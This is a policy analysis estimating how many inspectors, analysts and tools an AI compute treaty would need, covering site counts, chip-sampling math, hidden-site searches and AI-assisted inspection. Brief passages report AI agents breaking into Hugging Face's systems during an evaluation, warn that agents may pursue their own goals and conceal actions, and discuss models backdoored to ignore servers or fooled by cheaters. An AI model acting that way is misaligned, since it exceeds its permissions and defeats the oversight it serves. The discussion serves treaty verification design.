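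METR could publish its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, even with the closer access it gave. More evaluators would not have prevented the redactions. Treaty inspectors would have legal rights that these teams lack, but they might face a host determined to deceive them. The announced work concerns models and company practice, so it offers no evidence on how many people it takes to count chips or trace cables.

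### Choosing between visits and presence

The next table compares four arrangements at one site under the same assumptions as before. Visiting inspectors have 52 field days a year. The weekday team has the same allowances for absence and rotation as the permanent team, but no separate chief.

| Arrangement | Inspectors per site | Yearly cost | Hours with an inspector present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two planned visits a year, four people for five days | 0.8 | €0.1 million | 1% |
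| Unannounced visits on 52 random days, two people | 2.0 | €0.3 million | 5% |
| Two people every weekday, eight hours | 3.7 | €0.6 million | 24% |
| Two people at all hours | 18.2 | €2.7 million | 100% |

Inspectors who work only weekday office hours predictably leave a site unwatched for 64 hours each weekend, from 5 p.m. on Friday to 9 a.m. on Monday. In that time, a site of 10,000 H100-equivalents could break a 10²⁴ FLOP limit twice. An operator could also save a training run each morning and resume it each evening, finishing in two nights. Varying the inspectors' hours would help at no extra cost, since an operator who doesn't know which nights are free has to risk being caught.

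Random visits are much more likely to coincide with a long violation than a short one. With 52 random days a year, a violation that lasts 30 days has a 99% chance of overlapping at least one visit, but one that lasts two days has only a 26% chance. With 12 random days a year, the chances fall to 63% and 6%. Even an inspector who is in the building at the time still has to notice something. Breaking a 10²⁷ FLOP limit would take years, so even monthly visits would give inspectors many opportunities to detect it.

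The visits also have to be a surprise. If inspectors need a flight and several hours on the road, the operator may have time to stop a run and remove the evidence. Inspectors who live in the region would give less warning and spend less time traveling. If each worked 155 shifts a year on site, as a resident could, 20 inspectors could make weekly two-person visits to about 30 data centers, but they could barely keep one under constant watch.

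Inspectors who are always on site can respond fastest. At night, they can examine a broken seal at once, watch a repair or make sure no truck is loaded unseen. But they can't tell what a server is computing by looking at it, so without a workload check, even a hundred inspectors in the building could miss an illegal run. A reliable workload check would remove much of the reason for a night shift, unless the treaty requires somebody to respond within hours.

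Timing also matters when evaluating models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model could not have caught a recent incident in which OpenAI's systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development. This is a good reason to have specialists at the developer during training, but they don't have to be there at night.

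Familiarity is another risk of long residence. The Soviet inspectors in Utah spoke at service clubs and went to sports events, which probably helped relations between the countries. But inspectors who spend years beside the same operator may become reluctant to accuse people they know. Moving them every year or two would reduce the risk, but it would require more training and more time learning each building.

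For most sites, random visits by inspectors based nearby look like a better use of people than constant presence. Constant presence is easier to justify at a few very large sites, where the team costs little compared with the chips, or during the first months of a treaty, before inspectors have installed equipment they trust. Constant presence at ten very large sites would take about 180 inspectors, roughly two-thirds as many as the IAEA regularly deploys worldwide.

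## Counting sites and inspection days

The number of inspectors depends on the number of sites, whether inspectors visit or live on site. No complete list of the world's AI data centers exists. The best public data come from Epoch AI, a research group that finds large sites using satellite images, building permits and company statements. Its data covered 99 of these sites in early December 2026.

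### How much compute there is

Koopmanschap and Barten write that there are 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and that Epoch AI has identified the buildings that house 15% of them. Both figures need correcting. According to Epoch AI, manufacturers had sold the equivalent of 20.2 million H100s by the end of 2025. The number of physical chips is smaller. For example, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts one Google TPUv7 chip as about 2.3 H100s.

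The 15% figure is out of date. It probably comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, which reported in November 2025 that 13 American sites held about 2.5 million of roughly 15 million H100-equivalents. By the end of March 2026, Epoch had located 26% of the world's AI compute. By 3 December the share was 46%, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*.

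There are two ways to estimate the world's total H100-equivalents in December 2026. One starts from electricity. The five largest sites in Epoch's data have 4.85 million H100-equivalents and use 4.4 gigawatts for computing, or about 1,100 H100-equivalents per megawatt. At that rate, the 15.7 gigawatts at all 99 sites would power about 17 million. If those are 46% of the world's total, the total is about 37 million. The confidence interval for coverage gives a range of 22 to 57 million.

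The other way starts from sales. Voronoi's *Ranked* implies that manufacturers sold about 4.5 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025. Quarterly sales have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. If that growth continued, total sales reached about 42 million by the end of September 2026. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* assumes a one-quarter delay for installation, so most of the 42 million should be running by the end of December.

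The calculations below use 40 million. Both methods rely on Epoch's sales data, so their agreement is mainly a check on the arithmetic. Most of the sales estimates could be wrong by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, and they don't subtract retired chips.

### From compute to sites

The total number of H100-equivalents limits how many sites could reach a given threshold. If all 20.2 million sold by the end of 2025 were in sites of exactly 10,000, there would be about 2,000 sites. With 40 million, there would be 4,000 sites of that size, or 400 sites of exactly 100,000. The real numbers must be much lower, because the largest sites are far above either threshold. Colossus 2, in Memphis, has almost 1.5 million H100-equivalents, as many as 147 sites of 10,000, the smallest size the Middle agreement covers.

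On 11 June 2026, 39 of the sites on Epoch's list had AI chips running. Of these, 25 had at least 100,000 H100-equivalents each, and together they had about 89% of the compute on the list. By 18 November, 76 sites were operating and another 20 were under construction, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map*. If the same proportion of those 76 had at least 100,000 H100-equivalents, Epoch would know of about 50 such sites.

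It is easy to count unfinished sites as operating ones. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, estimates that more than 60 sites have a combined 12 million H100-equivalents, and equates this with 27% of the compute deployed as of July. That would put the world total in July at 44 million, which is too high. The 12 million appears to include capacity still under construction. A treaty would need to register these sites early, but inspectors would have no chips to count there yet.

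The other 54% of the world's compute, about 22 million H100-equivalents, is at sites that Epoch hasn't located. Epoch looks for the largest sites first, so the missing ones are probably smaller on average. The estimates below assume that 80% of this compute is at sites with 10,000 or more H100-equivalents, averaging 40,000 each. That adds about 430 sites to the 76 known ones, for roughly 500 in total. The total would be about 250 if the average were 100,000, and about 940 if it were 20,000.

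A 2023 estimate cited by Koopmanschap and Barten puts the number of data centers above 10 megawatts at 335 to 1,325. It includes data centers that do no AI work and probably misses many in China, so it only weakly supports a figure of 500.

For the Narrow agreement, if a third of the unlocated compute in sites above 10,000 is in sites above 100,000, averaging 150,000 each, there are 38 such sites in addition to the 50 known ones. Subtracting about ten in other countries leaves roughly 80 in the United States and China. Epoch attributed 1.12 million H100-equivalents to Chinese owners at the end of 2025, enough for at most 11 sites of 100,000. That figure excludes smuggled chips, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, and China has bought more since. Allowing for ten Chinese sites and 70 American ones seems reasonable.

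Some sites would be close to the threshold for inspection. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts the capacity of Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, at 7% of Colossus 2's. That is about 103,000 H100-equivalents, so a small change in how the treaty measures Huawei's chips could decide whether inspectors may enter.

Estimating inspections for the Broad agreement means counting both the places that have chips now and the places that would have them afterwards. On the assumptions above, 4.3 million H100-equivalents are at sites with fewer than 10,000. If 3.3 million are at sites that average 3,000 and the other million are in clusters that average 100, about 11,000 places would have to give up their chips. Moving these chips into new monitored sites of at least 10,000 would add at most 430 sites. That would bring the total to about 900 monitored sites, or fewer if existing ones had room for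 the chips.

The count also includes chip plants, packaging plants and chip stores. Scher and Thiergart estimate that there are fewer than 20 cutting-edge chip plants, and Koopmanschap and Barten mention a handful of packaging plants and memory makers. There seems to be no published count of packaging plants, server assemblers or chip stores, so the numbers in the table are assumptions. The Narrow agreement covers the fewest of these sites because most advanced chips come from Taiwan, where a treaty between the United States and China would give inspectors no rights.

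| Example | Data centers | Plausible range | Plants and stores (assumed) | Monitored sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 80 | 45–130 | 10 | 90 |
| Middle | 500 | 250–940 | 50 | 550 |
| Broad, after small clusters have moved | 900 | 250–2,100 | 100 | 1,000 |

The top of the Broad range assumes that there are many medium-sized sites and that the treaty lets sites of 1,000 H100-equivalents register and stay where they are.

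The counts also depend on how a site is defined. Epoch treats buildings as one data center if they have the same owner or operator and are near each other, usually less than 10 kilometres apart. It counts OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, as one data center, although the site's power use suggests seven or eight buildings. A treaty that counted each building separately would list many more sites, but its inspectors would not necessarily have much more work.

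Without limits on growth, the table would soon be out of date. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, more than 100 million H100-equivalents will be running by the end of 2027. The number of sites should grow more slowly, because the size of the largest site has doubled every seven months and much of the new compute will go into very large campuses.

### The formula for field inspectors

As before, the number of field inspectors is sites × visits a year × team size × days per visit, divided by field days per inspector. The number of sites comes from the register once the treaty is in force, and until then from estimates like those above. Visits a year could be based on the time a site needs to break the training limit, on experience elsewhere (the IAEA averages 2.3 verifications per site), or on a number set in the treaty. Team size depends on the tasks. Two people are enough to count chips,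 but a team that also has to seal cameras and trace cables needs more skills than two people are likely to have. Days per visit depend mostly on the size of the building and the number of chips to check. The best available figure for field days per inspector is the IAEA's 52.

Suppose every visit takes four people five days, or 20 person-days.

| Example | Sites | Person-days at two visits a year | Person-days at twelve visits a year |
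|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 90 | 3,600 | 21,600 |
| Middle | 550 | 22,000 | 132,000 |
| Broad | 1,000 | 40,000 | 240,000 |

For comparison, the IAEA reported 14,302 field days in 2023. If each inspector spends 52 days a year in the field, the Middle agreement would need about 420 field inspectors for two visits a year and about 2,500 for monthly visits. The uncertainty about data centers changes the result by a factor of less than four, whereas going from two visits a year to twelve multiplies it by six. Better satellite data would therefore narrow the estimate less than deciding how often to visit.

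Under the Broad agreement, inspectors would also have to supervise the one-off removal of chips from 11,000 places. If two inspectors spent one day at each, the work would take 22,000 person-days, excluding travel. Finishing within the 120 days in Scher and colleagues' draft, or about 86 weekdays, would require at least 256 inspectors working every weekday. Spread over two years, the same work would take 11,000 person-days a year.

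### How many chips a team must check

The size of the random sample depends on how small a discrepancy inspectors need to find. Suppose a site has declared *N* chips, and *D* of them are missing or altered. If inspectors check *n* chips at random, any particular bad chip has a chance of *n/N* of being in the sample, and a chance of 1 − *n/N* of escaping. The chance that all *D* bad chips escape is therefore about (1 − *n/N*)^*D*. Call the highest acceptable chance of missing them all *β*. Solving for *n* gives:

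*n ≈ N(1 − β^(1/D))*

For 95% confidence, *β* is 0.05. The table shows the result for a site with 100,000 chips.

| Missing or altered chips | Share of the site | Chips to check |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10% | 30 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 300 |
| 100 | 0.1% | 2,950 |
| 10 | 0.01% | 25,900 |

The number of chips inspectors must check depends almost entirely on the share that are bad. Finding a 1% discrepancy takes about 300 checks whether the site has 10,000 chips or a million. But a treaty's members would care more about how many chips are missing, because that determines what a cheat could do with them. The same theft is harder to detect at a larger site because it is a smaller share of the chips. If 1,000 chips are missing from a site of a million, the discrepancy is 0.1% and takes about 3,000 checks to find, compared with 300 for a 1% discrepancy.

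The training limit determines how many missing chips matter. With 1,000 stolen H100s, a cheat could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 12 days, but would need 32 years to reach 10²⁷. Under a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, inspectors could reasonably look for a loss of 10,000 chips, which takes 30 checks at a site with 100,000 chips.

The formula assumes that inspectors recognise every bad chip they examine. If they recognise only half of them, they need about twice as many checks. The formula also assumes that the operator can't guess which chips are in the sample or swap chips while the inspectors are walking over. Inspectors should therefore draw the sample on arrival, from a register that the operator can no longer change, and have cameras on the doors and racks.

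Inspectors can also use sampling to check what the chips have computed. The idea of sampling AI chips in this way comes from Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* Under Shavit's proposal, software built into each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model the chip is training. Inspectors would later retrieve snapshots from a random sample of chips, and the developer would have to show that each one came from a permitted training run.

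For this purpose, inspectors can treat all the world's declared chips as a single population. Suppose an illegal run uses 10,000 of 40 million declared chips, each with the power of one H100. By the formula above, inspectors who sampled about 12,000 chips worldwide would have a 95% chance of including at least one of the 10,000. That is an average of 24 chips at each of the Middle agreement's 500 data centers, compared with the 300 per site needed to find a 1% discrepancy at each one. However, the worldwide sample works only if the chips kept reliable snapshots during the run, and it can't reveal chips missing from a particular building.

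### From samples to days on site

Suppose a pair of inspectors needs five minutes to walk to a rack, find a chip and test its identity. The pair would then need 25 hours to check a sample of 300 chips. A team of four, working as two pairs that each spend six hours a day among the racks, could finish in about two days. The same team would need about 20 days for 2,950 chips and almost 700 days for all 100,000.

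Five minutes per check is a guess, and the estimated inspection time is proportional to it. If an operator has to shut down a server before inspectors can read a label, the check could easily take half an hour. A sample of 300 would then take the team more than 12 days. Inspectors should time the check in trials before negotiators fix the length of a visit.

A five-day visit leaves three days for everything else. The team could use one day to meet the operator, read the electricity meter and draw the sample, and another to inspect cameras, seals and walls. The last day would be for anything that didn't match. If only the inspection of cameras, seals and walls takes longer when there are more buildings, each extra building adds four person-days, so a visit to a campus of eight buildings would take 48 person-days instead of 20.

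At a site of 10,000 chips, the team would walk less but still check 300, so its visit might take four days instead of five. Cutting the threshold from 100,000 to 10,000 adds so much work because each newly covered site takes nearly as long to inspect as one ten times its size.

### Searching for hidden sites

The formula for field inspectors doesn't cover the search for undeclared sites, which depends on the number of suspicious buildings, tips and sales records to follow up.

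Koopmanschap and Barten describe a program by Joshua Clymer that classifies satellite images of buildings. It recognised every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed four smaller ones, of 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. Cooling towers help identify the larger data centers, because only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have one, compared with 43% of bigger buildings. At 0.1 megawatts, a data center can use the same kind of packaged air conditioner as 43% of American commercial buildings.

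Even large AI data centers can lack the usual visible signs. Epoch's *Methodology* describes a standard Amazon data center that can house tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips but has no obvious cooling fans outside. Epoch expects this design to become less practical as chips draw more power in less space, but a government trying to hide a site would have reason to use it anyway.

Much of Epoch's success also depends on published information. It learned of Amazon's sites in Mississippi from the New York Times, searched satellite images of the county for cleared land, and confirmed the find by comparing the buildings with an Amazon data center in Indiana. American permit records often give a data center's address and number of backup generators. In countries that don't publish such records, an analyst would have to rely more on satellite images or turn to an intelligence agency.

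Electricity records help identify data centers, but they also bring innocent sites under suspicion. Cryptocurrency mines, smelters, paper mills and cold stores all draw steady power day and night, as data centers do. The United States had 137 known cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of about 10 gigawatts, according to a government count that Koopmanschap and Barten cite.

The next table shows how the work might grow as the threshold falls, assuming an analyst spends half a day on each candidate building and works 200 days a year.

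| Smallest site sought | Candidate buildings (assumed) | Person-days for a first look | Full-time analysts for one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100-equivalents (10 MW) | 2,000 | 1,000 | 5 |
| 1,000 (1 MW) | 30,000 | 15,000 | 75 |
| 100 (0.1 MW) | 1 million | 500,000 | 2,500 |

The numbers of candidate sites are rough. The estimate of 2,000 sites above 10 megawatts allows for up to 1,325 data centers, plus mines and factories. The estimate of 30,000 sites above 1 megawatt is the top of the 2023 estimate for data centers above 0.1 megawatts, which stands in here for data centers above 1 megawatt plus similar-looking hospitals and hotels. The estimate of one million sites above 0.1 megawatts is probably low, because the United States alone has millions of mid-size commercial electricity customers.

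If one building in 20 still looks suspicious after the first look and takes another ten person-days to check, the totals double. Some of those buildings would need a visit. At the draft treaty's limit of 20 challenge inspections a year, inspectors would need five years to visit 100 buildings in one country.

Below about 10 megawatts, it makes more sense to trace who bought the chips than to employ 2,500 people to look at air conditioners. Epoch traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents to named large companies. Of the rest, 3.36 million belonged to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners outside China, enough for 336 sites of 10,000 each. Most of these owners are probably legitimate businesses that would declare their chips. An investigator with legal access to sales records could rule out many of them quickly, but tracing chips through a chain of resellers in several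 countries might take months.

Koopmanschap and Barten think that on the order of a million H100-equivalents might remain untraced after a thorough search. They treat this as an approximate upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. A cluster that size could reach 10²⁷ FLOP in about 12 days, so tracing the last few percent of chips matters most and is also likely to be slowest.

They also argue that if inspectors track every new chip, the search is needed only when the treaty starts, because no new chips can reach a hidden site. The inspectorate could then borrow most of the analysts for a year or two. But some members would probably want the search to continue in case the tracking failed, and smaller hidden sites would become worth finding as training came to require less compute. Depending on these choices, the search could take five analysts or several hundred, so its headcount is less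 certain than any other in the inspectorate.

### When politics sets the number of visits

The number of inspections in a treaty may have little to do with these calculations. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Earthquake sensors couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed a yearly quota of on-site inspections. According to Daley's *Proving the Negative* (2026), the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three a year and Washington asked for seven. Both numbers reflected how much uncertainty each government was willing to accept, and neither came from a technical expert. The Soviets also saw inspections as opportunities for espionage. The talks failed, partly over other issues, and the treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

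Suppose, for illustration, that sensors recorded 50 ambiguous tremors a year, one of them was a secret test, and inspectors chose which to visit at random. Three inspections a year would have a 6% chance of including the test, and seven would have a 14% chance. Over five years with one secret test each year, the chances of catching at least one would be 27% and 53%. Real inspectors would do better by picking the most suspicious tremors, but neither quota could make detection close to certain.

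The quota for challenge inspections would have little effect on the size of the inspectorate, though governments could argue about it for years. If a challenge inspection of a data center took ten people seven days, three a year would need 210 person-days and seven would need 490. The difference is the work of five or six inspectors. Even Scher and colleagues' limit of 20 would take only 1,400 person-days for each country that received all 20.

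A quota on routine visits would matter much more. Under the Narrow agreement, visiting every data center twice a year would mean 140 visits to the United States and 20 to China. American officials might refuse to host seven times as many visits as China. If each country agreed to host 40 visits a year, American inspectors could visit every Chinese site four times, while Chinese inspectors could visit only 40 of the 70 American sites. That would halve the total from 160 visits to 80, and the time spent on data-center inspections from 3,200 person-days to 1,600.

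Politics also affects the inputs to the sampling formula. Daley expects governments to argue about how large an undeclared run inspectors must be able to detect, how quickly, and with what probability. The size of the run influences *D*, and the probability determines *β*. Raising the required confidence from 95% to 99% increases the sample for a 1% discrepancy from 300 chips to 460. Requiring inspectors to find a discrepancy of 0.1% instead of 1% increases the sample tenfold.

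Opponents of a treaty can use real technical doubts to demand ever stricter standards. In the test-ban debate, one concern was that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The technique was real, but nobody was sure how well it would work in practice, and opponents could cite the case most favourable to a cheater as proof that no inspection system was good enough. Claims about hidden data centers or training runs split among many sites could have the same effect. Stricter standards would require more visits, which would expose more secrets and could make the inspected country want to allow fewer visits.

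Daley recommends running joint tests before negotiating positions become fixed, agreeing on assumptions about how a cheater would behave, and stating uncertainty openly. A test of inspection visits could be quite small. Two governments could remove a few hundred chips from a cooperating data center, send in a team that doesn't know which ones, and record how long the team takes to notice they are missing.

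## Tasks that sensors and software could take over

Equipment can do some of an inspector's work, but it has saved the IAEA fewer person-days than one might expect. Since 1998, some of the agency's cameras and sensors have sent readings straight to headquarters, where staff can review them without traveling. According to the IAEA, it monitored 165 facilities remotely in 2023 and maintained 1,376 cameras. Five years earlier, it monitored 137 facilities remotely and had 1,563 cameras. Field days rose by 5% over that period, even though remote monitoring spread to 20% more facilities. Xinhua reports that staff still had to verify more than 24,000 seals in 2025.

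### What saved person-days at the IAEA

In a 2024 study, a researcher tried to measure which innovations had reduced inspection work, using linear regression, which estimates how one quantity changes with each of several others when the rest stay the same. The quantity here was the IAEA's person-days of inspection in each year from 1980 to 2022. Four of the other variables should add work: the amount of nuclear material, the number of facilities, the number of enrichment and reprocessing plants, and the number of states with an additional protocol, which gives inspectors wider access. Three should reduce it: remote data transmission, voluntary contributions from member states, and "integrated safeguards".

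Integrated safeguards are a lighter schedule of checks for states where the IAEA has concluded that all nuclear material remains in peaceful use. For example, the agency may check spent fuel at a power plant once a year instead of every quarter. In the regression, each additional state under this arrangement was associated with about 176 fewer person-days a year. Voluntary contributions, which pay for things like equipment and training, had no detectable effect. Each additional stream of remote data was associated with about 2.5 more person-days, although the researcher had expected fewer.

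Inspectors may have used the saved time for other checks, as the researcher suggests. Or the IAEA may have installed remote equipment mainly where work was already growing, in which case the equipment didn't cause the increase. The agency estimated that remote monitoring saved about 277 person-days in 2010, equal to 2% of the field days it reported for 2023.

The figure of 176 person-days per state is also uncertain, though the direction of the effect is easier to believe. The regression uses only 43 yearly totals, and most of its variables rose over the period, so it can't separate their effects cleanly. Multiplying 176 by the 69 states under integrated safeguards in 2022 gives about 12,000 person-days, almost as many as all the field days of 2023. A 2004 estimate was far lower, at 5% of all person-days and 20% of those at reactors and uranium-fuel plants.

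In an AI treaty, sensors would probably save the most work if members accepted fewer visits because of them. Under the Middle agreement, cutting visits from twelve a year to two would reduce fieldwork from 132,000 person-days to 22,000, and no tool that only shortens each visit could save as much. But states usually undergo several years of closer scrutiny before the IAEA gives them a lighter inspection schedule, and the two rivals in the Narrow agreement might never trust each other enough to accept one.

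### The work that equipment adds

People have to design, install, repair and protect this equipment. The IAEA's *DIS Programme*, which sets out development work for safeguards, has separate plans for seals, cameras, unattended measurement and remote data transmission. The agency's 2026 budget gives instruments and information technology a combined €43.2 million, 63% as much as it gives the three divisions that carry out inspections.

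By a rough calculation, maintenance could use up two-thirds of the time that automation saves. In the five-day visit described earlier, a team spends two days checking 300 chips. If the chips could prove their identity over the data center's own network, the check might take half a day, and the visit would need 14 person-days instead of 20. Across the Middle agreement's 550 sites, with two visits a year, that would save 6,600 person-days. But if each site has 40 cameras, sensors and other devices, each device fails once in ten years, and each repair takes one technician two days, the 2,200 repairs a year would take 4,400 person-days. The net saving would be 2,200 person-days a year, or 10% of the 22,000 that the visits would take without automation.

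The operator's own repairs also create work. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) estimates one unexpected hardware failure for every 50,000 hours of chip use, based on Meta's training of Llama 3. At that rate, a site with 10,000 chips would have almost five failures a day. If the Middle agreement covered 35 million chips, one failure in ten required opening a sealed case, and an analyst took 15 minutes to review the footage of each of those repairs, the reviews would occupy 96 people full-time. Software that could clear nine out of ten of those repairs as ordinary would reduce that to about ten people.

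Every connected device also gives attackers another possible way into the inspectorate's systems. The IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026) lists 17 capabilities for which the safeguards department most needs outside support. Seven of them concern data systems, cameras, analysis software, staff computer skills or recovery from disasters such as a cyberattack. An AI inspectorate that also relied on donations for such work could be unable to afford replacement cameras.

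### Sorting the tasks

The table sorts the main tasks by what could do them. "Now" means existing tools can do most of the work while people handle the exceptions.

| Task | Group | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Review camera footage | Now | Software can pick out movements for a person to check |
| Compare power and network readings with declared work | Now | The readings are numbers, and unusual ones can go to an analyst |
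| Review logs and re-run samples | Now | Software can repeat the computation and report mismatches |
| Balance the chip register and trace shipments | Now | Most of the work is matching records |
| Take a first look at satellite images | Now | Most buildings are easy to rule out |
| Translate documents for analysts | Now | A rough translation shows which ones need close reading |
| Check code and firmware against written rules | Now | AI can search for faults, and an engineer can confirm them |
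| Confirm chips' identity without a visit | New hardware | Current chips may not withstand attack by a state |
| Count the computation each chip has done | New hardware | Existing counters can't resist a determined owner |
| Record all traffic entering and leaving a site | New hardware | Nobody has yet tested a complete device |
| Install, seal and repair equipment | People | Buildings differ, and the work is physical |
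| Search for hidden rooms and cables | People | The operator can hide things from fixed sensors |
| Design devices and choose what they must prove | People | A mistake here would affect every site |
| Interview staff | People | Witnesses need to trust the person they talk to |
| Weigh the evidence and accuse a state | People | Somebody has to answer for the conclusion |
| Negotiate access | People | Only governments can agree to concessions |

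For some tasks, whether software can replace inspectors depends on whether operators try to hide what they are doing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes classifiers that used signs such as power use and network traffic to recognise AI training, with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model. But those operators were cooperating, and nobody has systematically tested the classifiers on operators who disguise their work.

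Even if no one cheated, software with 95% accuracy could produce a lot of false alarms. If 500 data centers each ran 1,000 jobs a week and the software wrongly flagged 5% of them, it would raise 25,000 false alarms a week. At half an hour each, reviewing them would take about 400 people. The inspectorate would need either a better classifier or a second tool to investigate the alarms.

### AI as a tool of the inspectorate

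AI agents, models that carry out long tasks using other software, could be that second tool. An agent could read the log behind each alarm, compare it with earlier jobs and write a short explanation for an engineer. If agents correctly cleared 95% of the false alarms, 20 people could review the rest.

The IAEA already uses AI to review surveillance footage and find relevant open-source information, according to *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification*, its report on a January 2025 workshop. The agency has since started a program called SGAi to find and deploy further uses. One companion project, SGLean, aims to simplify procedures and automate repetitive tasks. Another, SGLake, will bring the safeguards department's scattered data together on one secure platform. An AI inspectorate could avoid some of this work by choosing common data formats before its first inspection.

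**Footage.** Software often does work that no inspectorate would hire people to do. With 20 cameras at each of 550 sites, the Middle agreement would produce 264,000 hours of footage a day. Watching it at 20 times normal speed would take about 3,000 people. If software noted 100 events a day at each site and wrongly flagged three of them, 13 people could review the flagged events at two minutes each. The software would not really save 2,987 jobs, because without it most of the footage would realistically go unwatched.

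**Code.** Some of the best evidence that agents can find weaknesses in software comes from the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during an evaluation. Xinhua's *Traditional safeguards for AI agents are unraveling* (2026) reports that a UN scientific panel concluded people had overlooked basic security practices, so the incident is weaker evidence that agents can find flaws in carefully built firmware. Still, an engineer who starts with an agent's list of suspicious passages should finish sooner than one who starts with the whole program. In the earlier example, 30 engineers reviewed 1,000 training applications a year. If agents halved the reading time, 15 would be enough, though two people would still have to sign each approval.

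**Proofs.** AI can also write mathematical proofs for a proof checker, a program that confirms that each step follows from the previous ones. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) cites formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, about the flow of fluids, and a formalization of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, about prime numbers. Rivals would find such proofs useful because each side can run the checker on its own computer, without having to trust whoever wrote the proof.

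An inspectorate could ask for a proof that a protocol reveals only the agreed information, or that a device's firmware rejects unauthorized changes. Such proofs would reduce the time cryptographers and hardware-security engineers spend checking each other's reasoning. They would still have to decide exactly what to prove, and a correct proof about the wrong property could give false confidence. A proof about a chip's design also doesn't cover a chip that the factory has secretly altered.

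**Satellite images.** Software such as Joshua Clymer's program can already pick out large data centers. For smaller sites, software could reduce the number of analysts needed for the first look, but not for the follow-up. The earlier estimate for sites of about 1 megawatt was 30,000 candidate buildings, with 75 analysts for the first look and another 75 to follow up on the one building in 20 that still seemed suspicious. If software ruled out 80% of the buildings and analysts double-checked 2% of those, the first look would need 16 analysts. The follow-up would still need 75, so the total would fall from 150 to 91, or by 39%.

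**Translation.** Software should save more work on documents than on conversations. Lawyers would want a person to check any wording that an accusation depends on, and a frightened witness may not want a machine in the room.

### Errors on easy tasks

Models that can prove difficult theorems still make mistakes on simple questions. Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The best five models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but they averaged only 85.8% when they had to be right on every repeated try and every close variant of a question. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text.

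Models also showed consistent weaknesses on the 2,876 questions in *HumanSightBench* (2026), which cover tasks such as reading text in images and counting and tracking objects. Camera review involves similar tasks, so an inspectorate should be slower to rely on AI for it than for reading logs.

These percentages aren't error rates for inspections, because Kelly and colleagues built their test from questions that at least one model had already got wrong, and monitoring the same door with a fixed camera is an easier task. The best five models all reached 100% when one success in several tries was enough, so many of their errors are inconsistent. An inspectorate could therefore run each check several times and send any disagreement to a person. If disagreements were as common as in the test, people would have to review roughly one case in seven.

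Repeating the software's checks wouldn't help if a cheat found a way to fool the model every time, so people would need to examine a random sample of the cases it cleared, including some at every site.

### Whose model would it be?

A government might refuse to rely on a model that its rival built, because the rival could have trained it to ignore a certain arrangement of servers. Nobody can yet inspect a model's parameters well enough to rule that out. The model could also misbehave even if nobody intended it to. The UN panel warned that current training can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal their actions.

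One reply is that both sides could choose a model together, inspect it and each run a copy. Cankaya and colleagues point out that a model can give bit-for-bit identical output if the hardware, software and grouping of requests are the same. The two governments could therefore compare outputs to confirm that neither had changed the model's answer. But both copies could have the same hidden flaw, and either government could test ways of cheating on its own copy until it found one that went undetected.

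It would be safer if each side also ran a private model on the same evidence, inside the data center so that no footage or logs leave. A person would review anything that any of the three models flagged. If each model wrongly flagged 3% of the events in the footage example, this would take at most 38 reviewers instead of 13. The extra reviewers seem worthwhile because neither side would have to trust the other's model.

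Automating these tasks would not settle who makes an accusation. The accused government will want to question the people who made it, and other members will want to know who is responsible before they impose a penalty. The IAEA's workshop report says that AI cannot replace inspectors and analysts or recommend safeguards conclusions. Some of its technical claims, such as that AI does not reason, now seem outdated, but better models don't remove the need for accountability. In July 2026 the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said that a human should still make the final decision, according to RIA Novosti's *Гросси призвал при развитии ИИ оставить решения за человеком* (2026).

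### Savings that depend on new hardware

With on-chip reporting, a chip would keep a secure record of how much computation it has done. Inspectors would then have fewer logs to check and might need to make fewer visits. The H100 already has counters that track its operations, but Nvidia designed them for debugging, and an owner can access them through the firmware. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop secure versions, which would then take four more years to spread widely enough. If the firms started at the end of 2026, inspectors could rely on the chips at scale between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

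Automated location checks could come sooner. Servers at known places would time how long a chip takes to answer a coded message. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a quick answer means the chip is nearby. The same source cites an estimate that the system would need several dozen servers and cost less than $1 million over several years. A few engineers could probably run it, but it would reveal only that a chip had left the region, so somebody would still have to check the racks.

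Network recorders would also save inspectors work. The design by Cankaya and colleagues stores digital fingerprints of all the data that enters or leaves a data center. Inspectors later pick fingerprints at random, and the operator must produce the matching data to be checked in a secure facility. Checking 3,200 records this way would give a 96% chance of finding a problem that affects one record in a thousand, however much traffic the site has. The number of engineers needed would then depend mainly on how many records failed the check.

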